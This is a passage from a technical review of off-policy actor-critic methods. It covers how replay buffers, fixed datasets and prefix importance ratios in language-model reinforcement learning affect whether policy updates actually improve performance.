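where q_π includes the future bonuses. The old policy is always available as a choice, so this quantity can't fall in any state, and the usual unrolling proof gives an improvement everywhere. The proof assumes a finite number of actions. It lets the designer restrict the shape of the action distribution, for example to a Gaussian, but one policy must be the best choice in every state at once. Haarnoja and colleagues accordingly say that the exact algorithm is practical only with a table. The version for neural networks maximises the average of this quantity over the buffer.

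The three-state problem shows what can go wrong when a policy update maximizes an average over states instead of choosing the best action in each one. Suppose the policy takes A0 with probability 0.9 in every state, and τ is close to zero. Under the old action values, always taking A0 in S0 and A1 in the aliased states gives the highest average over the log. This change raises the average of the old values from 1.08 to 1.275, but J_μ falls from 1.08 to 0.375 because the agent now goes to S1 and takes the action that earns nothing there.

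More recent work has the same limitation. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, replace the expected return with

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)],

which penalises variable returns when β is negative. Their off-policy gradient averages over the behaviour policy's states and drops the change in action values. They prove that a small enough step lowers no state's value if the policy is tabular, and then build a neural network algorithm on TD3, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

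Convergence proofs don't fill this gap. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) proves that an off-policy actor's parameters approach the set of points where the average behaviour-weighted update is zero, if the critic is stable under the behaviour policy's data. But in the three-state problem, that update becomes zero at the poorer policy.

There is a guarantee for policies with shared parameters, but it requires fresh data. *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees* (Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues, 2023) starts from a lower bound on the return of any new policy. The bound is the current return plus a linear prediction of the change, minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy and another for critic error. If the predicted change exceeds the two penalties combined, the new policy is better, whatever network produced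 it. The first penalty must be strong enough to outweigh the curvature of the return.

The linear prediction weights states by the current policy's discounted visitation, so the agent must estimate a new gradient in each round. It can then take many steps without further interaction with the environment. Vaswani and colleagues call these steps off-policy, but the state weights come from the policy at the start of the round, as in trust-region methods. A replay buffer that mixes data from thousands of old policies doesn't provide those weights.

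### Can a large network make the weights irrelevant?

If g(s) = 0 in every state, the parameters are a stationary point under any state weights, because a weighted sum of zeros is zero. Graves and colleagues state this as their Proposition 4 and call its premise the strong growth condition, a term from optimisation theory. They suggest that a network with enough capacity might reach such a point, and that this partly explains Off-PAC's success with large networks. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* cites some theoretical and empirical evidence that the state weighting causes no trouble when networks are large enough.

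The proposition describes only the end point of training. It doesn't show that training reaches such a point, that performance never drops along the way, or that the final policy is good. For example, a softmax policy that always takes the worst action also has g(s) = 0 in the limit, because its probabilities no longer respond to the parameters.

A small change to the three-state problem shows how large those losses can be. S1 and S2 are no longer aliased. Their feature vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 between them, while S0 has its own parameters. The policy can now take the right action in every state, which gives a J_μ of 1.625. Training uses exact action values and small steps, and it starts with a 99% chance of A0 in S0 and a 90% chance of A0 in S1 and S2.

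S2 has three times as many records as S1, and the update at first makes A0 less likely in both states. In S1, where A0 is the right action, its probability falls from 90% to about 54%, and J_μ drops from 1.15 to about 0.95. By then, the policy distinguishes the two states well enough for S1 to recover, and J_μ then rises toward 1.625. The semi-gradient eventually reaches the best policy, but stopping training at the low point would leave a worse policy than the initial one.

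The network must also be able to tell the states apart. Young and Sutton's experiments with DQN fit the capacity explanation because only the larger network did well. The errors in those experiments came from the critic, though. Extra capacity doesn't help if different states produce identical observations, as in the image-based office task that Graves and colleagues built. The agent in that task would need to remember how it reached the room. In robotics, a missing sensor can also make different states look identical.

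### How recent are the data in a replay buffer?

When an agent collects its own data, each policy is usually close to the one before it. If the buffer contained only data from the current policy, states would have their on-policy weights, and a small step would be safe under the same conditions as before. A buffer that also contains older data is somewhere between on-policy and fully off-policy.

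A small share of the agent's own data can be enough to make the update go in the right direction. For the robot that can't read its battery, the operator's log produces an update in the wrong direction because the battery is high in only 20% of records. The update changes direction once that share exceeds 23%. The battery is high 71% of the time under the robot's own policy, so about 6% of the buffer has to come from the robot. Adding 6,300 of its own records to 100,000 of the operator's would be enough. In the original three-state problem, about 13% of the data has to come from the agent if it takes A0 in S0 90% of the time.

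Even recent data can span a lot of learning. In the Half-Cheetah experiment, SAC learns to run after about 200,000 steps. At that point, the buffer of 100,000 records still holds data from about step 100,000.

*Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift* tested how the age of replay records affects DDPG. In one experiment, DDPG trained only on records that were at least a set number of episodes old. Returns over ten runs fell as this delay grew, and training without a delay was consistently best. In another, DDPG trained only on the latest episodes. Recent records were often the most useful, but a short window had to cover enough of the state space. When it did, the full buffer had no particular advantage.

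These results fit the explanation that replay works because the data are recent, but they don't isolate the effect of the actor's state weights. The critic trained on the same delayed records, so it got late or no evidence about the actions that the current policy preferred, and a bad critic can ruin an actor even when its state weights are correct. The paper attributes much of the damage to poor value estimates.

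### Data from a different controller

Adding data from another controller breaks the link between the replay buffer and the agent's own behaviour. *MPC-Injection* (Xing, Ree and Plancher, 2026) deliberately added data from a model predictive controller to the replay buffers of SAC and TD3, leaving the reward and the update rules unchanged. Such a controller repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions with a model of the robot and carries out only the first.

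The reward for a simulated two-legged walker depended only on its forward speed. Without the controller's data, the agent learned to drag its torso along the ground. When the controller supplied 25% of the buffer, the agent walked upright in all five runs with SAC and all five with TD3. With 50% or more, it didn't learn a regular gait. Xing and colleagues attribute this failure to the actor's gradient, which then comes mainly from states the policy can't reliably reach by itself.

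Returns were similar at several of these ratios. The data therefore influenced which of several well-rewarded gaits the agent learned, and a chart of returns would not have shown the difference. With a simulated four-legged robot, replacing the trotting data with bounding data changed the gait from a trot to a bound.

Data from another controller can also raise performance. The four-legged robot completed a barrel roll when 25% of its data came from the other controller, but failed under the same reward with only its own data. Reweighting its own data with the exact emphatic weights could not have added the states it never reached. As in the delay experiments, the added data changed the critic's training as well as the actor's, so the results show that the mix of data matters but not how much of the effect comes from the actor's weights.

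### Does the update follow another reasonable objective?

The semi-gradient also follows a sum of state values with different weights, where a state's weight is its share of the data minus γ times its share after one step of π. Graves and colleagues suggest that this may help explain Off-PAC's good results. If none of the weights is negative, the update follows a reasonable objective, although not the one the engineer chose. A small step then can't lower the value of every state, which is what happened with the robot that can't read its battery.

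The weights are non-negative only if one step of π from the buffer's states reaches each state at most 1/γ times as often as that state occurs in the buffer. This allows an excess of 11% at γ = 0.9 and only 1% at γ = 0.99, the usual choice in deep reinforcement learning. For the robot, the excess for a high battery is 36%.

With on-policy data in a task that never ends, there is no excess and the weights are (1 − γ)d_π(s). So this explanation also works best when the data are nearly on-policy, and when γ is large, even a small departure from on-policy data can weaken it.

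A partial emphatic correction relaxes the condition considerably. With a share κ of emphatic weights, the weights in the implied objective become

d(s′) = d_μ(s′) − (1 − κ)γ Σ_s d_μ(s) P_π(s′|s).

At γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the allowed excess rises from 1% to 12%. A small κ may therefore help in practice, even though it fails in the three-state problem, where the mismatch is much larger.

Negative weights are dangerous when states share parameters. A tabular policy can have negative weights too, because the formula doesn't depend on how the policy represents states, but it still improves.

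### Fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a dataset that never grows, so its own recent data can't correct the state weights. TD3+BC, a common baseline, adds a penalty that keeps the policy's actions close to those in the data. Its actor maximises the average over the dataset of

2T × q̂(s, π(s)) − (distance from the recorded action)²,

where q̂ is the rescaled critic and T sets how much the critic counts. The penalty applies to actions, but it also limits the mismatch in states, because a policy that acts much like the data tends to visit similar states. Improvement then comes at the price of staying near the old behaviour.

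Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) studied whether several small steps work better than one large one in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* They trained a chain of up to four actors. The first stays close to the recorded actions, and each later actor stays close to the one before it. Every actor in a chain of K uses T/K in place of T, and only the last one controls the robot. All the actors average the critic over states from the dataset.

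The experiments used nine locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, with four training runs per setting. The table gives mean scores on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Range of T | One actor (TD3+BC) | Two actors | Three actors | Four actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

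One step is nearly as good as four when T is small. As T grows and the penalty matters less, the single actor gets much worse, while the longer chains decline less. The single actor's decline could occur because the policy moved to states where the dataset's weights are wrong, or because the critic overvalued actions that the dataset doesn't contain.

Choi and colleagues don't credit the smaller steps alone for the gains. In a control experiment, they kept each later actor close to the first actor instead of the one before it, and neither version was better on every task. The first actor in a long chain supplies the critic's targets and stays closer to the data, so the critic also trains differently. Choi and colleagues chose the three ranges of T after seeing the results.

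Their theory covers policies with shared parameters but guarantees less than it may appear to. Let F̂(π) be the average of the critic's values for the actions of π over the dataset's states. Let F be the objective that the engineer cares about, and let ε be the largest difference between the two on the policies in the chain. Their Proposition 3 is

F(π_K) − F(π_0) ≥ Σ_k D_k²/(2h_k) − Σ_k ξ_k − 2ε,

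where D_k is the distance between successive policies, h_k is the step size of stage k and ξ_k is the error in optimising that stage. The critic must stay fixed throughout the chain, whereas in the TD3+BC experiments it keeps learning. Each stage must also be able to keep the previous policy.

The proposition's guarantee depends on the choice of F. If F averages the exact action values of the old policy over the dataset's states, ε measures only the critic's error. The proposition then guarantees a positive average one-step gain, which is the first line of the Off-PAC proof and the only line that still holds with shared parameters. If F is J_μ, ε must also cover the change in action values as the policy changes. In the three-state problem, a critic that is exact for the starting policy gives a score of 1.275 to a policy whose J_μ is 0.375. ε is therefore at least 0.9, and the bound can't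 guarantee an improvement even though the critic has no error.

### Tests of different weights in deep networks

Several researchers have reweighted the records in a replay buffer, but mostly to train a better critic. *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights* (2020) adds a second, smaller buffer of recent data to SAC and TD3. A classifier trained to tell the two buffers apart provides an estimate of how much more common each state-action pair is in the recent data. The algorithm gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to visit. This is close to an on-policy correction, but the theory behind it concerns errors in the action values.

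On-policy weights aren't always best for a critic. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020) gives an example with a tree of seven states. The critic's targets in the early states depend on its values for the states at the ends of the branches, which appear least often in on-policy data. If the critic also shares parameters between states, errors at the ends may persist and spread to earlier states, even when the critic fits its targets as well as it can.

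The method in that post, *DisCor* (2020), gives less weight to records whose target values are probably wrong. It estimates how wrong they are from the critic's accumulated errors in the states that follow. Plain importance weights would have high variance and require the unknown frequencies of the buffer's records, so DisCor uses weights that stay fairly close to the buffer's distribution. Robohub reports an average success rate about 50% higher than SAC's on six simulated robot manipulation tasks. So state weights clearly matter for deep critics, but DisCor's weights don't estimate m(s)/d_μ(s), and the result doesn't show what the actor would gain from the emphatic correction.

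*Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that convergence theory usually assumes data straight from the behaviour policy, while practical algorithms sample from a buffer. It finds that sampling all records equally gives the critic the most accurate final estimate from a limited buffer, but sampling that favours coverage can get close to its own final estimate in fewer updates. The best weights for the critic therefore depend partly on how long it trains, while the emphatic weights in the actor's gradient depend only on the objective, the policy and the environment.

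A clean test would give two actors the same critic and data and change only the state weights in the actor's update. The closest experiment is Liu and colleagues' comparison of OPPOSD and Off-PAC, where the correction began to help once the learned policy had moved away from the behaviour policy. The recency explanation also stops applying at that point. Because the experiment used fixed logs, it doesn't show how much a similar correction would help SAC or TD3 when they keep refilling their buffers with their own data.

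## Does the problem arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it by reinforcement learning, developers sample responses to prompts such as maths problems, score each response, and make the tokens of well-scored responses more likely. One network chooses every token, so all states share parameters, and the responses usually come from a slightly different version of that network. The update can therefore fail in the same way as Off-PAC's. How often it fails in practice depends on how much the two versions differ over a whole response.

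### Prefixes as states

The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The next state adds that token to the prefix, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward usually arrives only at the end and is not discounted, so the objective is the start-state return, which here is the average reward over the prompts.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion different two-token responses, so a tabular policy is not feasible. The network reads the whole prefix, so prefixes are not aliased, and it could in principle choose differently after each one. But an update on one prefix also changes the probabilities after many others, so the state weights matter while the network is still learning.

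### How the two policies come apart

Generating responses is slow, so developers try to make several updates from each batch. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) split each batch into 16 parts and made one update with each, so the last part came from a policy that was 15 updates old. Many systems also generate and train at the same time on different computers, which adds to the delay between generating a response and training on it. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) note that several versions of the model may write parts of the same response.

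The policies can differ even without any delay. Generation and training usually run on different software, which adds numbers in different orders and rounds them differently, so the same parameters give slightly different probabilities. The gap can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a token has a probability of 0.9 in the generation software and 0.001 in the training software.

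### The exact correction

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree, and exactly one path leads to each prefix. The probability of reaching a prefix is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let ρ_i be the importance sampling ratio π/μ for token o_i after prefix s_i. The probability of the prompt cancels, which leaves

d_π(s_t)/d_μ(s_t) = ρ_1 ρ_2 … ρ_{t−1}.

This product corrects how often the prefix appears, and another factor, ρ_t, corrects the choice of the current token. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the correction the same way.

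The product is also ACE's emphatic trace with no discounting and with interest only at the start of each episode. Only one path leads to each prefix, so the trace here is the exact factor rather than a noisy sample of it, and an algorithm doesn't need to learn any weights.

Many algorithms use only ρ_t. As in Off-PAC, this ratio corrects the choice of each token but not the weights on the prefixes. GRPO, a common one of these algorithms, also gives every token in a response the same score, the response's reward compared with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) adds that the value of what follows each token also reflects the behaviour policy, because that policy wrote the rest of the response.

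We can see both errors by treating the three-state problem as a language model that writes two tokens. The response "A0 A0" earns 2, "A1 A1" earns 1, and mixed responses earn nothing. The model has one probability of A0 for the first token and another for the second, and the second probability doesn't depend on which token came first. As before, the behaviour policy chooses A0 25% of the time and the target policy 90%. The table shows how much the expected reward appears to rise for each unit of probability moved to A0.

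| Ratio applied to the response's reward | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Current token only | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| All tokens up to the current one | −0.25 | +1.7 |
| Whole response | +1.7 | +1.7 |

The exact gradient is +1.7 for both tokens. If each update uses only the current token's ratio, both have the wrong sign. Including the earlier tokens' ratios corrects the second update, because it restores the weight of the prefix A0. The first update is still wrong, because the reward reflects how the behaviour policy finished the response.

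Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, and Lei and colleagues both prove that the prefix ratio, the product up to the current token, gives the exact gradient when the algorithm knows each token's advantage. But both groups' experiments use one score per response, so the middle row of the table applies to them.

The example exaggerates the usual mismatch, because in practice the behaviour policy is normally a recent version of the target policy. But *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) proves, also with two tokens, that the mismatch in prefixes can be arbitrarily large. The target policy may almost never produce the first token even when the ratio for the second token is exactly 1.

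### Small ratios over long responses

If every token in a response has a ratio of 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. If every ratio is 0.99, it is about 0.00004. A few responses can therefore dominate an update, as with the emphatic trace. Zhang and colleagues show that if the token ratios are independent and each has variance v, the variance of the prefix ratio after t tokens is (1 + v)^t − 1. With v = 0.001, the variance is 1.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 3,000 after 8,000, the longest response in their experiments. The ratio for the whole response has a higher variance than the prefix ratio at every position except the last, where the two are equal.

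Their algorithm, CTPO, limits the prefix ratio to a range that widens with the square root of the token's position. The range is about 0.98 to 1.05 at the first token and 0.45 to 4.9 at the thousandth, where a ratio of 21,000 would be cut to 4.9. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to solve maths problems using Python code, and tested them on four sets of competition problems.

| Method | Ratio | Qwen3-4B, average score | Qwen3-14B, average score |
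|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current token | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the response | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| CTPO | Prefix, with limits that widen | 51.4 | 58.8 |

With fixed limits of 0.5 and 5, the prefix ratio scored only 55.7 on the larger model, about the same as GSPO, so most of the gain on that model depended on the shape of the limits. GSPO's ratio is not an exact correction either. The geometric mean of a thousand ratios of 1.01 is 1.01, while their product, the exact correction, is about 21,000.

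### Training on old responses

Lei and colleagues tested the effect of staleness by storing each batch and training on it after a delay. The responses came from a policy 32 to 47 updates old when the delay was two rounds, and 64 to 79 updates old when it was four. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,000 maths problems and measured how often a single attempt was correct, averaged over seven benchmarks.

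| Method | No delay | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

GRPO and GSPO lost about ten points with a delay, and their training rewards swung widely. CISPO, like GRPO, uses the current token's ratio, but caps it at 5 and keeps every token. GRPO ignores some tokens whose ratio has moved too far.

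MinPRO, the remedy that Lei and colleagues propose, is CISPO with one extra factor, the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens. If the target policy was much less likely than the data-generating policy to write some earlier token, all the tokens after it count for less. The two methods use the same cap and loss, so comparing them shows the effect of this factor. It added 0.6 points with no delay, 2.6 with a delay of two rounds and 1.7 with four. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks. The scores therefore don't reflect any later collapse, and CISPO's training collapsed even without a delay.

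This is good evidence that the weights on prefixes matter, but not that the exact weights are best. When Lei and colleagues used the full product instead of the minimum, the score at a delay of four rounds was 52.7, lower than with no prefix factor. The minimum is also a poor estimate of the product. If a response has 1,000 ratios and each is 1.01, the minimum is 1.01 but the product is about 21,000. The minimum can't rise along a response, so it mostly reduces the influence of tokens that follow an unlikely choice. MinPRO may work because it limits the damage from stale responses, rather than because it approximates the exact gradient.

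### The same parameters with different probabilities

Rounding differences alone can ruin a training run. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mismatch between training and inference to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, an older format. FP16 covers a smaller range of numbers, so training with it requires rescaling to stop small gradients from rounding to zero.

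They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should bring its success rate close to 100%. They ran most methods in two software frameworks.

| Method | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a token-level correction for rounding, BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed later |
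| GRPO with a whole-response correction, BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Whole-response ratio without GRPO, FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The whole-response correction multiplied each response by its full ratio and dropped responses whose ratio exceeded 3. With FP16, the ratios stayed so close to 1 that the choice of algorithm hardly mattered.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) removes the difference by using generation software that reproduces the training software's probabilities bit for bit. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and a single update per batch, the training reward under ordinary generation software rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With exact probabilities, it reached 0.753. In a smaller model trained with GRPO, capping the token ratios and dropping responses with a large total mismatch brought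 the reward close to that of the exact version. In the experiments of *Beyond Precision* (2026), however, capping or dropping extreme ratios sometimes only delayed the collapse.

These collapses are weaker evidence about state weights than the delay experiments, because rounding differences cause a second problem. The optimiser improves the policy as the training software computes it, but the generation software writes the responses. In the first ten updates of one small run, 17.3% of the token probabilities in the generation software moved in the opposite direction to the one the reward implied, compared with none when the probabilities were exact. Reweighting prefixes would not fix this. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) identifies a related risk. If the generation policy is worse than the training policy, an update can improve on the generation policy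 and still make the training policy worse than it was before.

### When is the current token's ratio enough?

Zheng and colleagues, a team at Alibaba, make the main case for ignoring the prefix. They write each token ratio as 1 + δ_t. When the δ_t are small, the product over the response is approximately

1 + δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T,

because the remaining terms multiply two or more small numbers. The gradient of this sum is the gradient that the token-level method follows, so the method is correct to first order.

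The approximation needs the sum of the δ_t to be small, and in a long response that sum can be large even when each δ_t is small. With ratios of 1.0001 over 1,000 tokens, the approximation gives 1.1 and the exact product is 1.105. With ratios of 1.01, the approximation gives 11 and the exact product is about 21,000. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of the log of the prefix ratio grew with the square root of the position, whereas a steady drift would make the log grow in proportion to the position.

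Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They deliberately ran generation at lower precision than training. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with a token ratio was the most stable method and scored best. Without the ratio, training collapsed quickly. With two, four or eight updates per batch, stable training also required clipping, which ignores tokens whose probability has already moved far enough, and routing replay, which reuses the earlier choice of sub-networks when computing the update. Stable runs reached similar peak scores with one update per batch or several.

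They did not test a prefix ratio or a whole-response ratio, so their results show that a token ratio is better than none but leave open whether a prefix correction would help further. The runs without a delay by Lei and colleagues are more direct evidence on that question. In those runs, the prefix factor added only 0.6 points when the policies were at most 15 updates apart.

The theoretical guarantees are far weaker than these results. The error of the token-level objective shrinks with the square of the policy change, as in on-policy learning generally, but it can grow with the square of the response's length. The bound in *FlashREINFORCE* is A_max T² κ, where A_max is the largest advantage, T is the number of tokens, and κ is the average over positions of the largest divergence between the two policies at each position. For 1,000 tokens, the bound is below A_max only if κ is below one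 in a million.

Li and colleagues calculate a classical error bound of 1,677 for 4,096 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token and a reward of at most 1. Their own bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the two policies. Even the smaller bound guarantees an improvement only if the predicted gain is above 4.1, and the real gain can never be more than 1, although they call the result non-vacuous.

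Their practical remedy, trust region masking, drops a whole response if the two policies diverge too much at any of its tokens. Dropping only that token would leave later tokens in the update, even though the target policy might rarely reach them. In tests with Qwen3-8B-Base, training stayed stable with this rule, and also with a limit on the average divergence in its place. PPO-style clipping made training less stable than using the token ratio alone.

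Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main guarantee for masking requires a small divergence after every prefix the model could reach, in which case the rule never drops anything. If the rule does drop responses, only a weaker bound holds, and it gets worse with every response dropped. Longer responses also have more tokens that could break the limit, so a fixed limit discards long chains of reasoning more often than short ones.
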